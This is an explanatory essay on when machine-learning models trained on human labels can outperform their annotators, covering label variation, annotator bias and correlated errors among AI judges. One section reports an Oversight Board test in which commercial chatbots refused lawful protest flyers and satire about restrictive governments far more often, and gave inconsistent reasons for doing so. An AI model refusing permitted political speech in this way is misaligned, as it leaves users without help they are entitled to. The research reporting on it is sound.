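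In Goldberg's study, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the average psychologist and 0.31 for the average model. A model fitted to the averaged ratings did no better, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best psychologist scored higher than the averaged ratings, at 0.39, but Goldberg points out that without the diagnoses nobody could have reliably identified that psychologist.

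A trained model can pool judgements even when each comment has only one label, because it fits a single estimate to all the comments it treats as alike. Developers therefore get some of the benefit of having several people vote on each comment.

### Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

Many researchers have treated inter-annotator agreement as an upper limit on a model's performance. They reason that if two people agree on only 58% of comments, no model can be expected to agree with either of them more often than that.

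A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each flag a certain kind of comment 70% of the time, independently. They agree when both flag it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or neither does (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which is 58% of the time. A model that always flags it agrees with each annotator 70% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim with two simulated annotators, which labelled items with the same probabilities but independent chance variation. Each labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between an annotator and a model trained on their combined labels. The corresponding values of Cohen's kappa were 0.16 and about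 0.35.

The team then complicated the simulation. They made one annotator stricter than the other, varied how erratic both were, hid some of the information the annotators used from the model, and in half the runs made the model erratic too. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model was missing information. A difference in strictness widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

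The effect also appears in real systems. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, who found 20 systems that had exceeded the agreement between annotators on tasks such as picking out medical terms in clinical notes.

A model can agree with its annotators more often than they agree with each other by consistently giving their most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Showing that the model is more accurate than they are therefore takes separate evidence.

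### Chess players and their imitator

Chess supplies that evidence, since a game has a winner whatever anyone thinks of the moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used it to study when a model that only imitates people can beat all of them. They define *transcendence* as the case in which the model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data:

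R(model) > max R(expert i)

This is a harder standard than Goldberg's, under which a model had only to beat the one psychologist it imitated.

They first prove that pure imitation can't beat the best expert if every expert contributes equally in every situation. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the average of the experts' choices, just as the comment filter's estimate settled at the annotators' share. Its average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. For example, a model of three players who would score 50%, 60% and 70% against some opponent would score 60%. The proof doesn't cover cases where stronger players supply more of the data in the positions they understand best.

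The solution is to change how the model picks from its own probabilities. A language model normally draws its next output at random in proportion to them, and a setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier outputs. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 raises the leading move to 66%, and 0.1 raises it to over 99%. Close to zero, the model almost always plays the move that the experts collectively favoured most, which amounts to holding a vote.

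A vote of this kind can succeed even when most of the voters know nothing. For example, three chess players might be perfect in openings, middlegames and endgames respectively, and otherwise choose at random among ten legal moves, one of which is best. If positions are drawn equally from each phase, each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and so does a model that purely imitates them. But in any given position, the best move has a 40% probability averaged over the three players, and each other move has less than 7%, because the two players who don't know that phase choose at random. A low-temperature model therefore plays the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and another result for a single expert whose mistakes are random.

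The researchers trained models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, excluding games by players above a chosen rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against a standard chess program and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

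At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the weaker model a rating nearer 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

Most of the gains came from a limited number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, cautious play raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that ordinary players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

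Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest group failed to produce a better model because its members played too much alike. In positions common enough to measure, the spread of moves shrank as the rating limit rose. They think a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 is not just an erratic version of one rated 2000. This explanation is plausible, though three models are little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but that test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

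The paper states that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find. In the example with three specialists, the model played only moves that somebody already knew.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The learners described so far knew only what their teachers' choices revealed. A pretrained language model already has other knowledge, and the labels may do little more than show it which task to use that knowledge for. For example, a large model that has read thousands of arguments about ethics may need only a rough signal that its task is to judge whether an action is wrong.

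Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

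They measured success as the share of the gap that the student closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would score 90% after training on correct labels, the student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the share is one half.

They also found a share of roughly one half when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, learned language tasks from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The tasks came from 22 public data sets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all turned into two-way choices. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. The term makes it easier for the student to keep its own answer when the teacher's label contradicts it.

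The results were much poorer for reward models, and no method worked well on every kind of task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than their supervisors.

They also name two reasons why the experiment may make the method look better than it is. First, the large model had been pretrained on a great deal of text by capable people, so it outperformed the small model that supplied its labels, but not necessarily the people who wrote that text. Second, a large language model may not have learned how GPT-2 would get a question wrong, but its training text contains millions of examples of human mistakes. When the labels come from people, "what a typical person would answer" may therefore be an easier pattern to learn than the truth.

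### When the student avoids the teacher's errors

Training still rewards the student for matching the teacher, mistakes included. A piece of standard geometry helps to explain why it can nevertheless end up more accurate. Suppose that training picks, from all the sets of answers the student could give, the one closest to the teacher's labels. Suppose also that the correct answers are among those the student could give, and that any blend of two possible sets of answers is possible too. Then

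student's error ≤ teacher's error − remaining disagreement

where each quantity is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 0.20, and after training the student's answers still differ from the labels by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The student improves on the teacher by not fitting all of the teacher's labels. A student flexible enough to match every label has exactly the teacher's error. Because of this overfitting to the teacher, a more powerful student or longer training can make the result worse. Large networks don't satisfy the assumption about blends exactly, and they usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared differences, so the inequality explains how the gain can arise but doesn't predict its size in a real system.

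Goldberg's models benefited in a similar way. A weighted sum of 11 scores cannot represent a psychologist's bad morning, so the errors made on bad mornings dropped out. If a psychologist had always overrated patients with a high score on one scale, the weighted sum would have kept that error. A learner inherits the errors that follow a pattern it can pick up from its inputs.

The right answer must also have some support, either in the labels or in what the learner already knows. Low-temperature play works only if the good move is more popular than each bad one. Random weights work only if people have correctly judged the direction of each factor's effect. In the OpenAI experiments, pretraining could supply part of what the labels lacked.

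The learner also needs the relevant information. In simulations, models fell below their annotators' level of agreement only when they couldn't use information that the annotators could. A filter that receives a comment without the surrounding conversation has the same disadvantage, however consistent it is.

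## The case that many labels have no single right answer

Chess games have winners, and Goldberg's patients had diagnoses, so researchers could check whether a model had outperformed the people it learned from. There is no comparable outcome that shows whether a comment is rude. In the arguments so far, a label is an attempt at a correct answer, which annotators can miss and a model can sometimes recover. Other researchers think that questions about offensiveness, newsworthiness or helpfulness often have several defensible answers, and that a system should also learn the spread of labels.

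### Labels that differ without a mistake

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term *human label variation* for plausible variation in annotation, as opposed to differences caused by slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. "Does this image contain a bird?" usually has one answer. But if someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent," careful readers could take the reply as either a yes or a no. Plank cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their language data.

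Judgements about news stories and chatbot replies can also lack a single right answer. A council vote on bus fares might lead a local news site and never appear on a national one, and both editors could be right. A beginner who asks why a program crashes may want a patient explanation, while a professional may want only the corrected line of code.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call their approach *perspectivism*. In its weak form, developers collect many opinions on each example but then reduce them to one label. In its strong form, they keep every label through training and testing. The easiest way is to copy each example once per label, so a post with seven votes for "acceptable" and three for "abusive" appears in the training set ten times.

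They also apply the idea to medicine. When 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases, so the official answers didn't fully match any one expert's judgement. This example supports perspectivism less than it seems to, because a patient usually either has the disease or doesn't, and doctors who disagree about an image may be unsure or wrong. Keeping their separate labels is still useful because it records how hard the case was, but it doesn't make every diagnosis defensible.

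### A vote that drops the people affected

Someone posts a photo of a woman standing up from her wheelchair to reach a supermarket shelf, with the caption "It's a miracle! Give the chair to someone who needs it." Many wheelchair users can stand or walk a little, and they may recognise the joke as an accusation of faking, while other people may see only a joke.

Suppose 90% of wheelchair users would label the post abusive, against 20% of everyone else, and one annotator in ten uses a wheelchair. The share of the whole pool that would call it abusive is

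0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

If the platform picks three annotators at random, there is a 73% chance that none of them uses a wheelchair. The majority will call the post abusive only 18% of the time. With eleven annotators from the same pool, the chance of an abusive label falls to 5%. Adding annotators is supposed to clean up the data, but here it makes the label less likely to reflect the wheelchair users' reading.

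Recording the 27% instead of the majority label shows how many people disagreed with the majority, but not who they were. A swear word that bothers 27% of people, whether or not they use wheelchairs, would produce the same figure.

When labels are decided by majority vote, test scores can hide how much the labelers disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.73 once the earlier researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

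### Who finds what offensive

The percentages for the wheelchair post are invented, but researchers have measured how annotators' beliefs and identities relate to their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English without being hostile, and five contained swearing aimed at no group. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

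For the anti-Black posts, these were some of the correlations between an annotator's answers and average rating:

| Annotator's beliefs | Rated the posts offensive | Rated the posts racist |
|---|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks even offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

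A correlation of −0.57 is large for a study of this kind. It means that scores on the racist-beliefs scale statistically account for about a third of the variation between annotators in how racist they found the posts, which carelessness alone wouldn't produce.

Annotators' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. The researchers also expected white annotators to find African American English more offensive, but found no significant difference. Annotators with traditional values were somewhat more likely to object to swearing (a correlation of 0.25).

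In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Annotators' beliefs were linked to their ratings of anti-Black posts in the same direction as in the first study. Conservative annotators also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, a pattern that had barely appeared in the first study's 15 posts.

Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with scores from Google's Perspective filter. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team called the comparison a pilot.

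These results complicate perspectivism as well as majority voting. They show that much of the disagreement follows from annotators' beliefs, but not that every belief belongs in the training data. An annotator who dismisses anti-Black posts out of resentment has a consistent perspective, but a platform has good reason to exclude it. Somebody has to decide which variation is "plausible" in Plank's sense, and they can't do that from the labels alone.

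### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues explicitly leave that decision to whoever runs the classifier. Their method, *jury learning*, first predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film site predicts what each viewer will like. They trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

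The model combines information about the comment, the individual annotator, and groups the annotator belongs to, such as race, gender and political affiliation. The operator specifies the makeup of a twelve-seat jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

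A simplified version of the system would judge the wheelchair post abusive if at least half the jury were likely to call it abusive. With five wheelchair users among the twelve jurors, the expected share who would do so is 49%. With six it is 55%, so adding a sixth changes the verdict. The real system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, so someone whose post is removed can see whose opinion made the difference.

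The jury model's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points on comments not used in training, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning individual habits. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

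The team then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data would imply. On average, their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and annotators tended to disagree more about those comments.

The choice of jurors may not explain all of that 13.6%. The jury system and the standard classifier are different models, and the jury system was more accurate even at predicting the average rating of the people who had labelled a comment (an error of 0.27, against 0.41). Some verdicts might therefore have changed with any jury. A changed verdict also isn't necessarily better, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

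### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

Labels depend on the question asked, even when the jurors are the same. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, the group asked about facts reported more violations than the group asked for a verdict. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives the example of a forum that bans negative remarks about personal characteristics such as race or religion. Annotators were more likely to say that a comment contained such remarks than that it broke the rule.

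Vague wording can't fully explain the gap. If "high in sugar" were merely hard to judge, the two groups should have split in the same proportions. But people who gave a verdict and then marked the features that justified it marked 11 of the 12 features as present less often than the factual group did. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of the doubtful ones, where at least a fifth of the factual labels differed from the majority. It made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after the features, or whether they were asked if an item complied with the rule or violated it.

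The researchers' suggestion that people give the benefit of the doubt can be written as a standard decision rule. Let p be the chance that a meal breaks the rule, a the cost of a false accusation and b the cost of missing a violation. Reporting a violation makes sense when

p > a/(a + b)

The threshold for reporting a violation is 50% if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, and 67% if a false accusation is twice as bad. At the higher threshold, someone who is 60% sure that a meal is high in sugar could reasonably tick "high in sugar" and still not report a violation. The study did not measure how bad each mistake was, so this explanation is a hypothesis, but the labels differed whether or not it is correct.

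A model trained on the factual answers judges more harshly because it learns how often people see the feature but not how reluctant they are to condemn. Suppose 60% of people say a certain kind of meal is high in sugar, but only 45% say it breaks the rule. With a 50% threshold, the model trained on factual answers rejects the meal and the model trained on verdicts accepts it. Neither group of annotators has made a mistake. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the question they asked annotators, and that anyone using a model to enforce a rule test it on verdicts from the setting where they will use it.

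### Political criticism across borders

What counts as acceptable speech also varies between countries, and a general-purpose model may serve people in many of them. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent the requests in English from Australia in March 2026.

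On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the other places. The gap was specific to this kind of request. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or government, the models declined 41% of the time for both groups of places, and they refused nearly all requests for material that justified or satirised violence.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write 59% of the flyers and limericks about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0% respectively, and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

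The test doesn't reveal the cause, and nothing in it traces the refusals to annotators' labels. The Oversight Board says the cause could be biases in the training text, later training meant to shape the model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, or a combination of these. It suggests that weaker differences may come from the text and stronger ones from the later training, but this is conjecture because the Board examined only the models' outputs.

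The models' own explanations don't settle why refusal rates differ between places. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about the Turkish president on the grounds that it made none about any political figure, yet it made one about Donald Trump in all five attempts. Local law doesn't fully explain the differences either, since Taiwan strongly protects speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Caution about people's safety may play a part. Among answers stating that there were no good reasons to protest, 57% of those about restrictive governments mentioned risk, compared with 12% of those about the other governments.

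Whatever the cause, someone in Brisbane who wants to hold a lawful protest against the Saudi government may get less help than a neighbour protesting against the British government, without being told that a different standard applies.

### When disagreement is carelessness

Perspectivists can trust dissent too much, because a data set that keeps every label also keeps the mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and they list separating these from real differences of view as an open problem.

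Clearer instructions remove some disagreement. The Oversight Board's reviewers worked from written criteria and agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal, with a chance-corrected score of 0.964. But a detailed definition of "toxic" settles contested cases according to the view of whoever wrote it. Detailed definitions also don't guarantee fair labels. Sap and colleagues point to evidence of bias against African American English in data sets whose annotators had followed them.

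*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement about chatbot replies mainly as a problem to reduce. It assumes that each pair of replies has an underlying true preference, though it describes this preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. Its method scores each annotator's reliability using the same kind of estimation as Dawid and Skene's, then measures how consistently the reliable annotators voted. Among equally reliable people, a five-to-nothing vote has a consistency of 1 and a three-to-two vote 0.03. The contested pair still counts in training, but with less weight.

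They report better results than standard training methods produce. If the two dissenters were tired, the method is right to give their preference less weight. But it also does this if they were beginners who needed the longer explanation, and repeated dissent of this kind can lower their reliability scores for everything else they label.

A better way to tell the two apart is to ask annotators for their reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a data set in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained each choice, and then judged whether each label made sense given its explanation. Someone who had misread a sentence would probably withdraw the label on a second look. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that the same set of labels can contain both noise and signal, so developers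 shouldn't treat all variation as one or the other. For the wheelchair post, a second round would also let one annotator tell the others that many wheelchair users can stand.

### Reaching one decision from many labels

A platform must still either remove the post or leave it up. Perspectivists reply that a model can learn from disagreement and still give a single answer, sometimes a better one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared image classifiers trained on majority labels with classifiers trained on the share of votes each label received. Training on vote shares raised accuracy on ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, even though the researchers scored the classifiers against the most common human answer.

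*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which two simple approaches, training on annotators' vote shares or treating each annotator's label as a separate example, outperformed more complex ones. It also points out that the scores often used in such work measure how closely a model's probabilities match the annotators' votes, not whether its decisions are good. A model that predicts exactly 27% for the wheelchair post would get a perfect score, but the platform still wouldn't know whether 27% is enough to remove it.

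To use a jury, a platform also has to predict how individual people would label something, and results are mixed. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in which teams predicted each annotator's labels on four data sets. On a data set of possibly ironic replies, with 506 annotators and nine languages, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time. Always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. Systems did far better on two small data sets where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their choices.

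Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system a lot, but demographic information helped it hardly at all. Some smaller models did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. This fits the findings on toxicity, where beliefs and individual habits were more informative than group membership. It also suggests that filling jury seats by race or gender is a crude way to represent a point of view. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new person's labels.

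Collecting enough labels for this is expensive. Using language models instead of a varied group of people might cost less, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research showing that the spread of their answers only partly matches the pattern of human disagreement.

A platform that uses majority voting still relies on a jury. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, that jury was in effect 74% white, although nobody had chosen its members to serve as one. They recommend that any organisation using a jury-based classifier publish the jury's make-up and let the public try alternatives, so that people can challenge the selection much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the exclusion of a juror.

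## Do trainers' errors cancel out, or do trainers share them?

When a question has a right answer, a model's chance of improving on its annotators depends largely on how often they make the same mistakes. People who expect a model to repeat its trainers' errors assume that annotators tend to get the same examples wrong, while those who expect it to do better assume that the errors mostly fall on different examples. Any real group of annotators makes some errors of each kind.

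### What a shared 10% does to a vote

Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, produce a majority label that is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose that each is still right 80% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 10% of posts, perhaps the ones with British teasing that none of them knows. On the other 90% of posts, each is right with probability 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three is then right with probability

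0.9 × [(8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9)] = 0.9 × 0.966 = 0.869

| Number of annotators | Unrelated mistakes | All wrong on the same 10% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | just under 90% |

Adding more annotators cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The overlap in their errors lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points with three votes, a drop that is easy to miss in a small pilot, but it causes nearly all the remaining errors with eleven votes.

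Shared mistakes also make the labels look more accurate than they are. If each post is either rude or acceptable, two of these annotators agree on 82% of posts, compared with 68% if their mistakes were unrelated. A developer who saw 82% agreement and assumed the mistakes were unrelated would conclude that each annotator was right about 90% of the time.

### Wrong answers in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. One of the sets has 50 million sketches, so they used models to narrow the search. Each model made predictions for examples whose labels it had not trained on, and the researchers flagged those where it gave the recorded label a much lower probability than some other label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each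 flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flags they reviewed.

The resulting error rates averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, the set of sketches. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers, had an error rate of 5.8%.

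These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts examined a sample of ImageNet pictures, they also found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, which would put the total near 20%. But in more than half of those problem cases, both the recorded label and the alternative fitted the picture. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a single label that was clearly better than the recorded one.

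Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged. The ranking reversed only on the 1,428 pictures for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On these pictures, NASNet, a large network, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. A model can match many wrong labels on new pictures only if the mistakes follow a pattern, so the large network had probably learned one. But part of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the pictures. A ResNet-50 network flagged them, and the corrected label had to be the one it scored highest, which favours models that resemble it.

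Pictures with correctable labels made up 2.9% of the test. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on the corrected labels but still lose to it on the original ones. ImageNet had enough good labels to rank the models correctly, but a company's own hastily labelled data might not.

### A dialect that annotators misread

Some of the best evidence of a shared mistake concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in AAE means "I saw him yesterday". Google's Perspective filter gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

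The team studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech filters. A program used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in AAE. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection, of about 25,000 tweets, and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the other, of about 100,000. These correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were wrong, because the smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have turned up different kinds of tweet in each dialect.

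The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on held-back tweets:

| Training set | Dialect of tweet | Labels matched | Tweets flagged although annotators had not called them offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

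The last column counts only tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, so these false flags add to any mistakes in the labels. Even so, the classifier trained on the smaller set matched the labels more often for AAE than for white-aligned English. Its two AAE figures imply that annotators had marked at least 87% of the AAE tweets as offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging almost all of them. On separate tweets from people who had reported their race, this classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if its author was African American.

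To test whether missing information was misleading annotators, Sap and colleagues had three groups of crowd workers label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race instruction. They said such tweets offended them personally in 26.9% of ratings with the text alone and 18.0% with the race instruction. The drop with the dialect was smaller and not statistically significant.

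The experiment doesn't show which label was right for any tweet, and the researchers note that some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, many annotators had leaned in the same direction because they lacked one fact, and hiring more people who lacked it would not have corrected that.

Later evidence from some of the same researchers is mixed. Of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, only the one with more posts clearly linked conservative beliefs to harsher ratings of AAE. The problem also occurs in tasks other than detecting offensive speech. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work in which widely used language-identification programs were more likely to mistake AAE for a language other than English.

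### One person's habits

An annotator can also have a consistent habit that nobody else shares. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* tested how far models pick up such habits. Annotators wrote the questions or sentences in its three data sets, which gave their habits more chances to show than ticking a box would.

A small language model learned to recognise the five people who had written the most examples in one dataset, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. Telling the model who had written each example raised its accuracy on the actual task in all three datasets, by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though one of those gains could have been due to chance.

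The effect was largest in a set of 5,457 science questions written by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. The model's accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on questions by people absent from its training data than on a random selection. This drop was not mainly due to harder questions. In this set and one other, adding up to 30% of a prolific writer's examples to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples by 10 to 20 points. In the third set, which had 380 writers and more than 400,000 sentences, the same step made little difference.

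Individual habits therefore seem to matter less when many people contribute and nobody supplies a large share.

### Replacing people with AI labellers

Language models label data faster and more cheaply than people, and developers already use them to grade answers and supply rewards. Combining models from several companies may cancel out some of their mistakes, but only where the models don't all make the same ones.

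The models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

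*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy across 130 models. Both studies compared stronger models with weaker ones instead of following models over time. But new models are usually stronger, so mistakes are probably becoming more alike.

Voting helps little when models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right by majority vote, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, so no method of choosing among their answers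 could have scored above 97%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes, with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. (In the example at the start of this section, the correlation is 0.44, and nine annotators would be worth about two votes.)

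The panel of nine models matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, hardly more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method, which weights judges by their estimated reliability, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain vote.

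People did better by the same measure, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three data sets. But the majority human label was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people made was not counted as one. Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasts, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The human range comes from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

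Choosing models from different companies is a weak remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both are 20% and the errors are unrelated, the two models accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44 the figure is 11%. Lowering the correlation shrinks only the second term, and the gain disappears if the more unusual partner is also less accurate.

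The team tested this with 15 models, reading each one's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the team read the verdicts another way, the correlation also fell, but that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In a small comparison, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked.

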